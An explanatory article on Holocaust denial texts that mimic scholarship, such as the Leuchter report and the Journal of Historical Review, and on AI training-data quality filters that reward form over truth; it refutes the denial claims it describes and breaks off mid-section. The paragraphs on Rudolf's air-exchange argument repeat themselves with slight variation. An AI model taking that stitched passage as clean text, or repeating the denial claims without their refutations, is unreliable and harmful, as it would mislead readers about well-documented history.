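# Holocaust denial texts that imitate scholarship, and the quality filters used on AI training data

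## Denial literature and the filtering of training text

Holocaust denial is writing or speech that, against the evidence, rejects or minimises the Nazi genocide of the Jews or its scale, intent or methods. Some of it is crude abuse, but much of it imitates research. Deniers have produced footnoted books, laboratory reports and a journal laid out like an academic one. Such texts are pseudo-scholarly, meaning they look like research but their claims fail when readers check the sources or methods.

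Such texts are on the open web, the main source of training data for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a body of text that now runs to trillions of words. Nobody can read that much, so developers choose the text with quality filters, which are automatic rules or small models that keep or drop each document based on a score meant to measure quality. Most of these filters select for well-formed prose that looks informative, without checking whether it is true.

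### What counts as denial

The usual reference point for defining Holocaust denial is the *Working definition of Holocaust denial and distortion*, which describes denial as "discourse and propaganda that deny the historical reality and the extent" of the Nazi extermination of the Jews. The member countries of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) adopted it by consensus in Toronto on 10 October 2013. It has no legal force, though the United Nations General Assembly drew on it in a resolution of January 2022.

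The definition covers much more than the claim that nothing happened. It includes writers who accept that many Jews died but cast doubt on the gas chambers, the mass shootings or the intent to destroy a people, and writers who accuse Jews of inventing or exaggerating the genocide for money or political gain. IHRA lists "distortion" separately, which includes excusing collaborators and grossly understating the number of victims. In practice the two categories overlap, since a text that puts the dead at a small fraction of the real number fits both.

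Deniers usually call themselves "revisionists", a word that normally describes historians who revise an account because of new evidence or a better argument. According to *On Holocaust Denial (I)*, a set of lecture notes from Lund University, historians start with a question and draw a conclusion from the sources, while deniers start with the conclusion and distort the sources to fit it. Real revision in this field deals with why the Holocaust happened, who took part, and when, but deniers question whether it happened at all, which the evidence settled long ago.

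The Lund notes compare deniers with some American scholars who, after the First World War, attacked the official case for their country's entry into the war and the guilt that the victors had placed on Germany. Deniers claim these scholars as predecessors. But the scholars did not fabricate evidence or decide on their conclusions in advance, so a contrarian thesis, even one favourable to Germany, is not a sign of denial. The difference is in the method, which a reader can usually see only by checking the sources cited in the footnotes.

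The Nazi regime and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, in gas chambers and mass shootings and through starvation and abuse. The Holocaust is the best documented case of genocide, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Evidence*, and the evidence is of several independent kinds. The Jewish Voice and Opinion's *How Do We Know Anything about the Holocaust?*, by a co-author of the book *Denying History*, lists among others the Nazis' own letters, memos, blueprints and orders, the testimony of survivors and of the Jewish prisoners forced to carry bodies from the gas chambers, and depositions in which camp commandants and senior officials openly described mass murder. The record has gaps because the regime gave most killing orders by word of mouth and destroyed most of its records before the war ended, as the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Combating Holocaust Denial*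 explains. Enough survived for Robert H. Jackson, the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, to tell the court in November 1945 that books and records could prove every count of the indictment, according to the museum's account of the trials. The killers seldom issued death certificates, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Researchers Have Identified the Names of Five Million Victims* notes, but Yad Vashem, the Holocaust remembrance centre in Jerusalem, has now recovered five million names. About a million victims remain unknown, and Yad Vashem expects that many always will, according to The Algemeiner's *Names of 5 Million of 6 Million Jews Killed in Holocaust* (2025). Historians rest the case on the convergence of all this evidence, so even a sound objection to one document or building would not refute the rest.

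Early denial made little attempt to address evidence of this sort and, according to the Lund notes, consisted mostly of accusations. In the 1970s, deniers began publishing hardback books with footnotes, photographs, bibliographies and even criticism of other deniers, often through publishing houses they had set up themselves.

The new manner could persuade people who did not know the history. In 1992 an American television talk show invited two deniers on the theory that it should present both sides. The programme was not broadcast. According to the Lund notes, this was probably because the deniers came across too well, since neither the host nor the other guests knew enough to answer them. One denier argued that the figure of six million must be unsound because scholars' totals differ. But historians' totals lie between five and six million, and such close agreement between separate counts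 makes the figure more credible.

### From web page to training text

Most open pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a nonprofit has been building since 2008. It publishes a new crawl roughly every month. The October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for Mozilla, Baack (2024) examined 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 64 percent had used some filtered version of the archive.

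Common Crawl's archive is a sample of the web, selected according to how sites link to one another. Domains are ranked by harmonic centrality, which sums a domain's closeness to every other domain, measured in links, with nearer domains adding more to the total. The crawler fetches more pages from higher-ranked domains. The measure does not account for why one site links to another, so a link from a page refuting a text counts as much as a link from a page recommending it. Common Crawl also deliberately keeps hate speech in the archive because researchers need it for study, and its director told Baack that classifying content is up to whoever uses the data. Staff intervene manually only against spam.

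Developers therefore have to select the text themselves, and they do it in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for most stages. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases.

The first step is text extraction, in which software strips the code from each page and keeps the running text. This also removes the site's design, which might have warned a human visitor.

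The next filters are address blocklists, which remove pages from listed sites. The Olmo team used a list of spam and adult sites. The "safety" step for *AICC* (2025), a corpus built to test a new extraction tool, used lists of both addresses and keywords. An address blocklist removes a denial site only if someone has added that site to it.

The Olmo team next used simple rules to discard documents that were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too few letters, were highly repetitive, or contained stock spam phrases. It then discarded everything that was not in English. Together with the blocklist, these rules removed 84.6 percent of the collection and left 38.8 billion documents.

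The team then removed exact copies, near-copies that differ in a header or footer, and long passages that recur across pages, leaving 9.7 billion documents. About 96 percent of the original documents were gone before anyone used a quality score.

Next, a trained model gives each remaining page a quality score. Some pipelines also run a toxicity classifier, which flags insults, slurs, threats and similar language. A calmly worded text may contain none of these.

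The order varies a little between developers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that removed exact copies straight after extraction, which cut 245 billion pages to 97 billion. The remaining English web pages came to 100.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which a model processes text. Removing near-duplicates reduced this to 47.0 trillion, simple rules to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier to 6.7 trillion, under 7 percent of the 100.8 trillion.

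The early rules can discard good text and keep false text. Reflection AI's team applied a standard set to the mathematics, code and science pages they had already chosen to keep, and found that it would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in each group. The rules evidently filter text by its form, which is unusual in formulas and code but ordinary in an essay written in paragraphs, whatever the essay claims. Reflection AI lists about forty signals that its developers computed for each page at the outset. None measures whether the page's statements are true. The signals include word count, average word length, the share of words in capitals, repeated phrases, blocked terms and the site's blocklist category.

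### Scores and thresholds

A filter gives each document a numerical score. The developer sets a threshold and keeps only the documents whose scores fall on one side of it. The following example uses four invented pages and an invented filter that gives scores from 0 to 1.

| Invented page | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price list for kitchen blenders | 0.08 | dropped | dropped |
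| Angry post about a football referee | 0.31 | dropped | dropped |
| Footnoted essay arguing that the Great Fire of London never happened | 0.88 | kept | dropped |
| Encyclopedia entry on the Great Fire of London | 0.93 | kept | kept |

At 0.5 the false essay stays. At 0.9 it goes, but so does every accurate page that scores 0.88, and at no point has anything in the procedure detected the error. If the filter met 1,000 essays of this sort and 700 scored at least 0.5, their pass rate, the share of a group that a filter keeps, would be 70 percent. With *s*(*d*) for the score of document *d*, *t* for the threshold and *G* for the group:

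pass rate = (number of documents *d* in *G* with *s*(*d*) ≥ *t*) ÷ (number of documents in *G*)

For filters where a low number is the good one, the sign turns round.

In practice, the quality cutoff is often relative. Reflection AI's developers sorted their English pages by score into twenty tiers of equal size and kept the top nine. The Olmo team first divided pages into 24 topics, including politics, and ranked each page only against others on the same topic. A page then needs to score higher than other pages on its topic, which may be easy if many of them are poor.

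A high score can also determine how often a model trains on a page, beyond whether the page is included. Reflection AI's developers trained their model about twice on the best-scoring tiers, and about one and a half times on average on the retained English pages. On such a schedule, a model would see a false text that ranked near the top more often than an accurate text that ranked lower.

Developers have good reason to use these filters, because they produce better models for the money. Reflection AI's developers judged each candidate filter mainly by training models on the text it favoured and measuring how much computation they needed to reach a given level of prediction. Sampling high-scoring pages more often made training roughly 10 percent more efficient than sampling the retained pages evenly. "Quality" therefore largely means usefulness for training. Usefulness overlaps with truth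 to some degree, since reference works and textbooks are both useful and mostly accurate, but nobody designed the score to distinguish between them.

Three kinds of quality filter are in wide use. A perplexity filter keeps the pages whose words a small language model predicts well. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this favours text resembling the small model's training data, which is often Wikipedia. A reference classifier learns to tell a chosen set of good texts from ordinary web pages, then scores new pages by their likeness to the good set. The best known comes from a corpus project called DCLM. An educational classifier, such as the FineWeb-Edu classifier, learns to reproduce a large model's 0 to 5 ratings of how useful a page is for teaching. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) lists the FineWeb-Edu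 classifier's output as "educational value".

Two recent papers bear on whether these filters admit false texts that have the form they reward, though neither settles the question. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, compared the quality checks behind four well-known web corpora. They found that C4 and DCLM did not address factual accuracy, and that FineWeb and Nemotron-CC covered it only partly. They were presenting a competing pipeline that they credit with covering accuracy, so they had some interest in the result, and they compared what each pipeline assesses without measuring what it lets through. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested deliberately faulty material and concluded that curation retains documents for their format without checking whether the content is correct.

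Reflection AI's developers seem to have had a related worry. They assembled a small set of hard cases by hand, including well-written documents on taboo subjects, and tested existing classifiers on it. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. DCLM's classifier scored 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu's 0.52, against 0.91 for the developers' own. Because the set mixes several kinds of difficulty, these scores are not error rates for polished falsehoods, let alone for denial. No published study gives a pass rate for denial texts, so for now any estimate depends on how closely deniers have copied the form of scholarship and on what each filter measures.

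## The Leuchter report: denial in the form of forensic chemistry

In 1988, Fred Leuchter, a maker of execution equipment from Boston, wrote the best-known laboratory study in Holocaust denial for a criminal trial in Toronto. He claimed that chemical tests on pieces of wall from Auschwitz showed that nobody had been gassed there. The manager of the laboratory that ran the tests later called the results meaningless, and Polish forensic scientists ran properly controlled tests and found cyanide in all five of the camp's crematoria.

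### The trial and the trip to Poland

The defendant in Toronto was Ernst Zündel, a German living in Canada who published the pamphlet *Did Six Million Really Die?* A court convicted him in 1985 of knowingly publishing false news, but an appeal court overturned the verdict, and he faced a second trial in 1988. One of his advisers, the French literature academic and Holocaust denier Robert Faurisson, thought that someone who knew American execution chambers could testify that the gas chambers at Auschwitz would never have worked. The defence approached a prison warden in Missouri, who suggested Leuchter.

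Leuchter had a bachelor's degree in history and no engineering licence. In the documentary *Mr. Death* (1999), he explained how he came to be seen as an authority on gas chambers. He said that because he had built helmets for electric chairs, prison officials assumed he could build lethal injection machines, then gallows, and finally work on gas chambers.

Leuchter flew to Poland in February 1988 and spent a few days at Auschwitz-Birkenau and at Majdanek, another camp. He had no permission to take samples. He chiselled pieces out of the walls while his wife and a translator kept watch and a cameraman filmed him. He hid the bags of samples among dirty laundry to get them through customs. He told the laboratory in Massachusetts only that the material concerned a court case about an industrial accident.

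The judge, Ronald Thomas, accepted the report only as an informational exhibit, not as evidence, so Leuchter had to testify to its contents under oath. Thomas then barred him from testifying about how the gas affected people or how the crematoria worked, because Leuchter had no expertise in either. The judge considered Leuchter's opinion of the site worth no more than a tourist's. The jury convicted Zündel.

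The report spread anyway. Zündel's press published it in Canada, and David Irving, a British writer who later relied on it in a libel suit, published it in England. Its connection with a court also made it look more official than it was. The defence had commissioned it, but *A Study of the Cyanide Compounds Content In The Walls* (Markiewicz, Gubala and Labedz, 1994), the Polish work that refuted it, states that the Toronto court had.

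### The argument from cyanide

At Auschwitz the SS used Zyklon B, a pesticide made of pellets soaked in hydrogen cyanide, both to kill lice in clothing and to murder people. Leuchter reasoned that regular use of the gas must leave cyanide in the walls. He took 30 samples from the five buildings that had held gas chambers and one from a delousing building at Birkenau. According to Markiewicz and colleagues, the laboratory found cyanide in 14 of the 30, at 1.1 to 7.9 milligrams per kilogram, and 1,060 milligrams per kilogram in the delousing sample. Leuchter concluded from the gap that the first group of rooms had never served as gas chambers, and put their traces of cyanide down to a fumigation against typhus in 1942. The comparison cannot support that conclusion, for reasons of dose, time, weather and chemistry. (In the film he went further and called all the tests negative, which contradicts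 his own figures.)

Leuchter called the delousing sample his control. A control for this purpose would normally come from a place with little exposure to the gas, to show what an unexposed wall contains. Leuchter's came from one of the most heavily gassed buildings in the camp, and he had no sample from an ordinary barrack.

Leuchter also assumed that killing people takes more cyanide than killing lice, when it takes far less. *Report of Richard J. Green, PhD* (Green, 2001), the chemist's expert statement for the defence in Irving's libel case, cites figures from the manufacturer DuPont showing that 300 parts per million in air is rapidly fatal to a person without treatment. Insects can withstand many times that concentration, and delousing could require up to 16,000 parts per million for more than 20 hours.

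Some critics of Leuchter have made too much of this difference. Green points out that a low lethal dose does not prove that the SS used a low dose, since more gas kills faster. He estimates that they used 5 to 20 grams per cubic metre in the gas chambers, a range that includes the 8 grams recommended for delousing. The walls would still have had less contact with the gas than those of the delousing chambers, because the killing took minutes and the SS then ventilated the room.

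Green calculated the exposure for the gas chamber of Crematorium II from the historian Robert Jan van Pelt's estimate that the SS murdered 350,000 people there. At 2,000 people each time, this means 175 gassings, and at roughly 40 minutes each, about 117 hours of exposure. The SS ran one of the delousing rooms at least 450 times for about 16 hours each time, or 7,200 hours in all, about sixty times as long. In the film, van Pelt puts the number of dead at 500,000. With that figure, the delousing room still had more than forty times the exposure.

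The SS wrecked the Birkenau crematoria before they left, so the ruins had also been exposed to the weather for more than forty years when Leuchter arrived, while the delousing building still had its roof. Markiewicz and colleagues estimated that at least 35 metres of rain had fallen on the ruins since the war. They tested the effect by running a litre of distilled water over each of two half-gram pieces of gassed plaster. One lost 82.5 percent of its cyanide and the other 90.7 percent.

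One cyanide compound, a dark iron pigment called Prussian blue, does survive rain because it hardly dissolves. It visibly stains the walls of some delousing rooms at Auschwitz but not the remains of the gas chambers. Leuchter's test measured the cyanide in this pigment together with any other cyanide in the samples. Green observes in *Leuchter, Rudolf and the Iron Blues* that a high reading from a blue wall and a low one from an unstained wall add little to what a visitor can already see. To use the missing stain as evidence against gassing, deniers would have to show that Prussian blue always forms where cyanide gas is used.

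Prussian blue need not form on a brick wall exposed to hydrogen cyanide. The pigment contains iron in two chemical states, and brick supplies only one of them. Deniers have proposed that the gas itself produces the other. It dissolves in moisture on the wall and partly splits into cyanide ions, which bind to the iron and then convert some of it to the second state. Green thinks this plausible for the delousing rooms. But the conversion requires alkaline moisture, with a pH of 9 to 10, and a surplus of about 0.00033 moles of cyanide ions per litre.

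He then worked out what a gas chamber could have supplied. With 5 grams of the poison per cubic metre and 20 minutes of exposure, moisture on the walls could have taken up no more than about 0.02 moles of hydrogen cyanide per litre. At neutral pH, about 1 percent of this splits into ions:

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 moles per litre

That is too little for the pigment to form. A larger dose could raise the dissolved amount to 0.1 moles and the ions to 0.001, which is enough. But prisoners hosed the room down after gassings to clear away blood and excrement, and even a tenfold dilution would bring the ions back below the threshold.

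The weak point in this calculation is the pH. The Polish team measured 6 to 7 in nearly all their samples, but half a century later, and the walls may have been more alkaline in 1943. If the pH was 10, about 80 percent of the dissolved gas would have split into ions, and the argument would depend on the hosing and the short exposures. Green thinks the hosing could easily have diluted the cyanide a thousandfold or more, which would be more than enough.

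Nobody has fully explained the Prussian blue stains. Some delousing rooms have none, while others have blue patches on their outside walls, where no one used the gas. According to Green, a gas chamber used for murder at Majdanek has blue walls. He also notes that the Polish scientists failed to produce the pigment when they gassed building materials. Germar Rudolf, a denier with training in chemistry, exposed a brick to the gas and could detect no cyanide in it, Green adds. So a wall without Prussian blue may still have been exposed to the gas.

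Leuchter's second argument was about the buildings. He said he had looked for exhaust fans, gas-tight rooms and a means of heating the pellets, and found none. But he was looking at ruins, and the SS construction office's papers survive. Van Pelt reads several of them aloud in Fourth Floor Productions' film. In a January 1943 letter, the head of the office used the word *Vergasungskeller*, "gassing cellar", and someone in the office underlined the slip. In February and March the office ordered ten gas detectors, wrote about preheating a cellar and changing an air extraction system, and demanded a gas-tight door with a double-glass spyhole. Leuchter also claimed that gas so close to the ovens would have exploded, but hydrogen cyanide is explosive only from about 56,000 parts per million, nearly 190 times the rapidly fatal level.

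### Crushed samples

The samples would not have been comparable even if the walls had been. James Roth, the laboratory's manager, travelled to Toronto at short notice to confirm that his staff had done the analysis. He learned what the case was about only after he left the witness stand. "I don't think the Leuchter results have any meaning," he later told Fourth Floor Productions, and he said that in hindsight the test had been the wrong one.

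The pieces that Leuchter handed in ranged from the size of a thumb to half the size of a fist. The staff broke them up with a hammer, put some of the material in a flask with sulphuric acid and measured the colour that developed. Roth explained that cyanide reacts at the surface of a wall and probably goes no deeper than 10 micrometres, a tenth of the width of a human hair. He did not know which side of each piece had faced the room. Crushing the whole piece therefore diluted any cyanide in the surface layer with a large amount of material that could not contain it, which Roth compared to analysing the paint on a wall by testing the timber behind it.

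The size of the effect is easy to work out. If the gas reached one face of a piece and the material is equally dense throughout, then:

measured concentration = concentration in the surface layer × (depth of layer ÷ thickness of piece)

A layer 10 micrometres thick makes up one thousandth of a piece 1 centimetre thick. If the layer contains 1,000 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram, the crushed piece will give a reading of 1 milligram per kilogram, slightly less than the lowest positive result in Leuchter's report.

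Roth spoke of dilution by 10,000 or 100,000 times, which is too much for the pieces he described. If cyanide penetrates 10 micrometres, as he said, the lower figure would need a piece 10 centimetres thick and the higher one a piece a metre thick. The depth is also uncertain. Green calls it "somewhat problematic" because some of the blue stains in the delousing rooms go deeper. If cyanide penetrated a millimetre, a piece one centimetre thick would dilute it only tenfold. But Green regards the principle of dilution as beyond question, and it undermines Leuchter's comparison whatever the exact depth, because pieces of different thickness dilute the cyanide by different amounts and nobody recorded how thick the exposed layer was in any of them.

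The amount of cyanide a sample retains also depends on the material. Markiewicz and colleagues exposed building materials to the same gas for 48 hours. Two days later, wet old mortar held 2,700 micrograms of cyanide per kilogram and dry new brick held 4. Someone who compared those two samples without knowing their history might conclude that only the mortar had been exposed to the gas.

### The Kraków study

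In 1989, before its staff knew of Leuchter's report, the Institute of Forensic Research in Kraków offered to test the ruins but warned the Auschwitz museum that there might be nothing left to find. Its first tests, in 1990, found cyanide in seven of ten samples from a delousing room but in only one of ten from the ruins, a piece from Crematorium II. UPI (1990) reported that finding in November. Deniers obtained the preliminary report and published it without the scientists' permission.

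The institute then planned a larger study. Two museum employees who knew the layout of the ruins guided the team to the places most sheltered from rain. The team chipped or scraped off samples of only 1 to 2 grams and photographed the work. A different group at the institute analysed each sample three times and checked the results against standards of known concentration. The method could detect as little as 3 to 4 micrograms of cyanide per kilogram.

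They chose a method that leaves Prussian blue intact and so does not count the cyanide in it. They said they did this because they could not see how the pigment had formed in brick, and they mentioned another author's suggestion that it was paint. Green doubts the paint theory, and there is no record of anyone buying or applying such paint. His 2001 statement gives a better reason for excluding the pigment. A test that includes it measures both whether gas reached the wall and whether conditions then allowed the blue to form, and only the first was in dispute.

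These are the lowest and highest readings that Markiewicz and colleagues obtained:

| Place | Cyanide, micrograms per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Living quarters (eight control samples) | 0 |
| Cellars of Block 11, site of the first gassings | 0 to 28 |
| Crematorium I | 0 to 292 |
| Crematorium II | 0 to 640 |
| Crematorium III | 8 to 68 |
| Crematorium IV | 0 to 500 |
| Crematorium V | 0 to 248 |
| Delousing facilities | 0 to 900 |

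Leaving out the pigment mostly removes the very large gap between the delousing rooms and the gas chambers. Crematorium II, where the collapsed building gave the best shelter from rain, had the highest average of the five. Zeros among the positive results are to be expected if cyanide survives only in patches, and they are a reason to take many samples from each room.

Leuchter claimed that the cyanide traces he found came from fumigation, but the samples from the living quarters are evidence against this. The SS had probably fumigated these rooms once, during the 1942 epidemic, and the samples contained no detectable cyanide even though the rooms had stayed under a roof. The first of the new crematoria at Birkenau opened in March 1943, after that epidemic. There were only eight samples from the living quarters, and the scientists could say only that the fumigation was probable. Still, anyone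 who attributes the cyanide in the ruins to fumigation now has to suppose that the SS fumigated the crematoria much more heavily than the rooms where prisoners slept, and to find some record of it.

One of the team's side experiments is less convincing. They argued that carbon dioxide from the victims' breath would have made cyanide less likely to persist in the gas chambers. Yet fresh dry plaster took up far more cyanide when they mixed carbon dioxide into the gas, 5,920 micrograms per kilogram against 24 without it. The plaster gassed with carbon dioxide also lost cyanide faster, 73 percent in a month, compared with an average of 56 percent for the materials gassed without it. Rudolf emphasized the first result, and Green replied with the second. The finding of cyanide in the ruins does not depend on which of them is right.

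Others had looked for chemical evidence before Leuchter, although the English edition of his report presented it as the first forensic examination of the camp. Green, in *The Chemistry of Auschwitz*, points to forensic work done shortly after the war. In 1945, investigators found cyanide on ventilation grilles from Crematorium II.

### Rudolf's version and Green's reply

Rudolf wrote his own report in 1993 while a graduate student in chemistry. He took samples from various depths in the delousing rooms, found a lot of cyanide, and argued that the gas chambers should contain as much if the SS had used them for murder. He makes Leuchter's mistake of treating blue-stained walls as the standard for rooms where the pigment was unlikely to form. But Rudolf knew more chemistry, and Green concedes that answering him takes some work.

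One of Rudolf's arguments concerned how long the gas would have taken to clear. He asked readers to imagine a bucket of 100 blue balls. Each "exchange" adds one red ball and removes one ball at random, and he correctly said that half the balls are red after about 70 exchanges. He then stated that the fans in the gas chambers could manage at most 6 to 8 air "exchanges" an hour. A reader who combines the two claims will wrongly conclude that halving the amount of gas took around ten hours, and that prisoners could never have gone in to remove the bodies when witnesses said they did. But an air exchange moves a volume of air equal to that of the whole room, which corresponds to 100 balls, so by the same model the gas would halve in about 5 to 7 minutes.

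But an air exchange brings in a roomful of fresh air, which corresponds to 100 balls. Each exchange cuts the gas to about 37 percent of its previous level if the air mixes evenly, so at 6 to 8 exchanges an hour the amount halves every five to seven minutes. Green and a colleague, Jamie McCarthy, pointed out the double meaning in 1999. Rudolf blamed their translation, although they had quoted an English version. The wording was still online in March 2001.

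Rudolf also admitted to inventing expert witnesses. After German courts had rejected deniers' experts for lacking the right qualifications, he and others made up a person who had all of them, decided that this was unrealistic, and split the qualifications among several invented people. Some years after those trials and his own report, Rudolf conceded in writing that chemistry cannot "rigorously" prove or refute claims about the Holocaust. Green agrees that chemistry alone cannot prove mass murder, which is why historians also rely on construction documents, witness testimony and the perpetrators' confessions.

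### What a reader without chemistry sees

The full title of Leuchter's text includes the words "An Engineering Report". The text has numbered sections and appended scale drawings that mark where each sample came from. The results are in milligrams per kilogram, and they come from a real laboratory whose manager swore to them in court. Someone who checked would find that the laboratory existed and had produced those numbers.

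The report is flawed because its numbers don't account for details such as how thick each wall sample was, which side had faced the room, and how much rain had fallen on it. Readers will notice these flaws only if they already know that cyanide stays near a surface or that killing lice takes more cyanide than killing people. Roth was a professional chemist and had the samples in his own laboratory, but he did not see the problem until someone told him where they came from.

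The Kraków paper looks much like the Leuchter report. It also has tables, concentrations and an institute's name at the top. The most telling difference is its short table of control samples, in which every reading is zero.

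## Journals and footnotes: the Journal of Historical Review and Irving v Lipstadt

The *Journal of Historical Review*, which a Californian denial group published from 1980 to 2002, looked like an academic history journal but had no peer review, the process in which independent specialists read an article before an editor accepts it. David Irving, who published Leuchter's report in England, reached far more readers with his books on the Third Reich, which cited documents from German archives. In 2000 he lost a libel case in London after a historian and two assistants had spent more than two years comparing his work with its sources.

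### The Institute and its journal

Willis Carto, a far-right activist, and David McCalden, a former member of the British National Front, founded the Institute for Historical Review in 1978. At its first conference, in 1979, the Institute offered $50,000 to anyone who could prove that Auschwitz had gas chambers for killing people. Mel Mermelstein, a survivor of the camp, submitted evidence and sued when the Institute ignored it. In 1981 a Los Angeles judge took judicial notice that the Nazis had gassed Jews at Auschwitz in the summer of 1944, meaning the fact was too well established to need proof. The Institute settled in 1985 for $90,000 and a letter of apology.

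The journal first appeared in spring 1980 as a quarterly. Political Research Associates, a group that studies the American far right, describes the early issues as small, library-sized volumes meant for academics. The Institute turned the journal into a glossy magazine with more photographs and lighter prose, in 1992 according to Political Research Associates or in 1988 according to other accounts. Circulation rose to about 7,000 after a marketing campaign, then fell to 3,000 by the time the money ran out in 2002.

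The editorial board had members from at least seven countries. They included Faurisson, who had advised Zündel's defence, and the Italian denier Carlo Mattogno. Such a board normally gives an editor access to specialists who can spot a bad article, but these members could not give an independent opinion, even if they read every submission closely.

The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights group that tracks extremists, says in *Institute for Historical Review* that the Institute tried to avoid open slurs against Jews and to make its claims sound reasonable. But Political Research Associates quotes a March 1992 fundraising letter in which the Institute repeated an old antisemitic conspiracy theory, blaming Holocaust museums and Jewish student groups on a rich network bent on suppressing history.

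The Journal of Historical Review did not always keep up its scholarly manner. The historian Jonathan Petropoulos pointed out in 1995 that it ran racist essays alongside those about gas chambers. Another historian, Stephen Atkins, found that about a third of its articles dealt only with Holocaust denial. He thought the editors had cleverly mixed denial with articles that might pass for real historical revision.

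The Institute's name also helped, because it resembles those of the Institute of Historical Research in London and the Institute for Historical Study, a group of independent scholars near San Francisco. The San Francisco group's president complained in a letter to the American Historical Association that the deniers had falsely presented themselves as affiliated with the association.

### Circular citation

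Deniers often cite one another, which makes a claim seem to have several independent sources when it has one or none. For example, SPLC quotes an essay from the Institute's website in which the German writer Ingrid Weckert called the violence of Kristallnacht, the pogrom of November 1938, out of keeping with Nazi policy. Irving, who attended or spoke at five or more of the Institute's conferences, then cited her several times in his biography of the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels. The Institute in turn cited Irving, a "bestselling British historian", as someone who agreed with its writers.

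Irving did not tell his readers who Weckert was. Richard Evans, the historian who checked Irving's work for the libel trial, described her as a well-known antisemite and Nazi sympathiser with no standing as a historian.

At the trial, Irving relied on Weckert for when the Nazi leadership called off the pogrom. The judge, Gray, recounts in *Trial Judgement* that Irving suggested an order to stop had gone out by radio as early as 10 am on 10 November. The only record of the broadcast's content puts it in the afternoon, and the formal order came at 4 pm. The later time means that Hitler and Goebbels let the violence continue for most of the day. Goebbels also wrote in his diary that Hitler agreed with everything, which is hard to reconcile with Weckert's claim about Nazi policy.

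Readers can rarely trace such references to their sources. A bookseller writing as JF Ptak Science Books (2009) found a paper by Mattogno on the Institute's site that cited a scarce publication about the camps. The paper had dozens of similar footnotes, and he decided to check this one because he happened to have the publication in hand.

### Historians and their mailing lists

In 1980 the Institute bought addresses from the Organization of American Historians and sent its members a free copy of the journal. Some members protested, while others defended the sale on grounds of intellectual freedom. A panel that the organisation commissioned to study the journal found it "nothing but a masquerade of scholarship".

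The organisation's final statement seems to have been weaker than the panel's verdict. According to Deborah Lipstadt's book *Denying the Holocaust*, Elizabeth Jensen called the statement "ambiguous" in a letter published by the American Historical Association. In 1991 the organisation's newsletter printed a call for papers from the Institute. The editors defended this on free speech grounds.

The American Historical Association had similar trouble. It sold its mailing list to the journal in 1983, apologised, and set up a two-stage review of future requests. The rules allowed only mailings "of genuine professional historical interest", and a 1991 resolution stated that no serious historian questions whether the Holocaust happened. Yet in May 1993 another mailing from the Institute reached half of the members. The American Historical Association (1993) apologised to 7,000 people and partly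 blamed a misleading sample that the Institute had submitted. In its reply to Jensen, it added that the staff who reviewed the request were not historians and did not fully understand the issue. The policy was sound, but applying it required someone who knew what the Institute was.

Other people have mistaken the journal for scholarship even when no one was trying to sell them anything. An essay on PHDN, a website that documents denial, describes a final-year history student at Yale who found the journal listed among respected ones in an annotated bibliography and assumed it was respected too. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency, described the journal's contributors as a "faction of scholars and researchers" in a government report on wartime intelligence. The David S. Wyman Institute for Holocaust Studies demanded a correction, according to the History News Network.

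The Institute's board forced Carto out in 1993, and in 1994 he started a rival denial magazine, *The Barnes Review*. The Institute moved its own output to its website, where it keeps back issues of the journal. In 2009 the Institute's director, Mark Weber, conceded that as far as he knew, no university history department supported such work.

### The libel case

Irving was a harder case because he did real archival research. He had written more than 30 books, some for the most respected publishers, and many had received good reviews. Gray called the books eloquent evidence of his industry.

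Lipstadt, an American historian, described Irving in *Denying the Holocaust* as a denier who knew the evidence and bent it to fit his politics. Irving sued her and Penguin, her British publisher, over passages totaling no more than five pages. In the United States he would have had to prove that Lipstadt had recklessly disregarded the truth. In England, as the encyclopedia entry *Irving V. Lipstadt* explains, the defendants had to prove that what she had written was substantially true. This meant showing that he had distorted the evidence on purpose, not just that his books contained mistakes.

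The trial began in January 2000, lasted 32 days and included six expert reports for the defence, according to the Irving Trial Archive's *Irving v Penguin Books & Lipstadt*. Mr Justice Charles Gray sat without a jury. The defence called no survivors because it did not want to put the Holocaust itself on trial. Lipstadt did not testify. Irving represented himself and cross-examined the experts.

### Tracing the footnotes

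Evans, a professor of modern history at Cambridge, wrote the main report on Irving's methods. He and two of his doctoral students studied Irving's books, speeches and statements for more than two years, according to the blog post *Holocaust Denial on Trial* (2019). They checked what Irving had written against the original sources cited in his footnotes, according to the History News Network's *Richard Evans*. The report, *David Irving, Hitler and Holocaust Denial*, is 740 pages long.

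Nobody could check every footnote in 30 books, and Evans told the court that he had concentrated on what Irving called his "chain of documents", the records that Irving thought showed Hitler trying to protect the Jews. The transcript is on Emory University's website about the case, Holocaust Denial on Trial. Irving had picked out these documents as his best evidence, so he could hardly complain that Evans had looked for his weakest pages. But because Evans concentrated on them, his report gives no error rate for Irving's footnotes as a whole.

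Checking Irving's claims took far more space than making them. Evans needed 84 pages to check Irving's treatment of Kristallnacht, 46 for his account of the deportation of Jews from Berlin in 1941, and 56 for his claims about the death toll of a single air raid.

### Himmler's telephone log

At 1.30 pm on 30 November 1941, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, spoke by telephone from Hitler's headquarters to his deputy, Reinhard Heydrich. His note of the call includes the phrases *Judentransport aus Berlin* ("Jew-transport from Berlin") and *keine Liquidierung* ("no liquidation"). A train of Jews from Berlin arrived in Riga that day, and they were massacred on arrival.

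In the 1977 edition of *Hitler's War*, Irving wrote that Hitler had summoned Himmler and obliged him to telephone an order that there was to be no liquidation of Jews. In the introduction, he called the note "incontrovertible evidence" that Hitler had forbidden the killing of Jews in general, and he printed a photograph of it.

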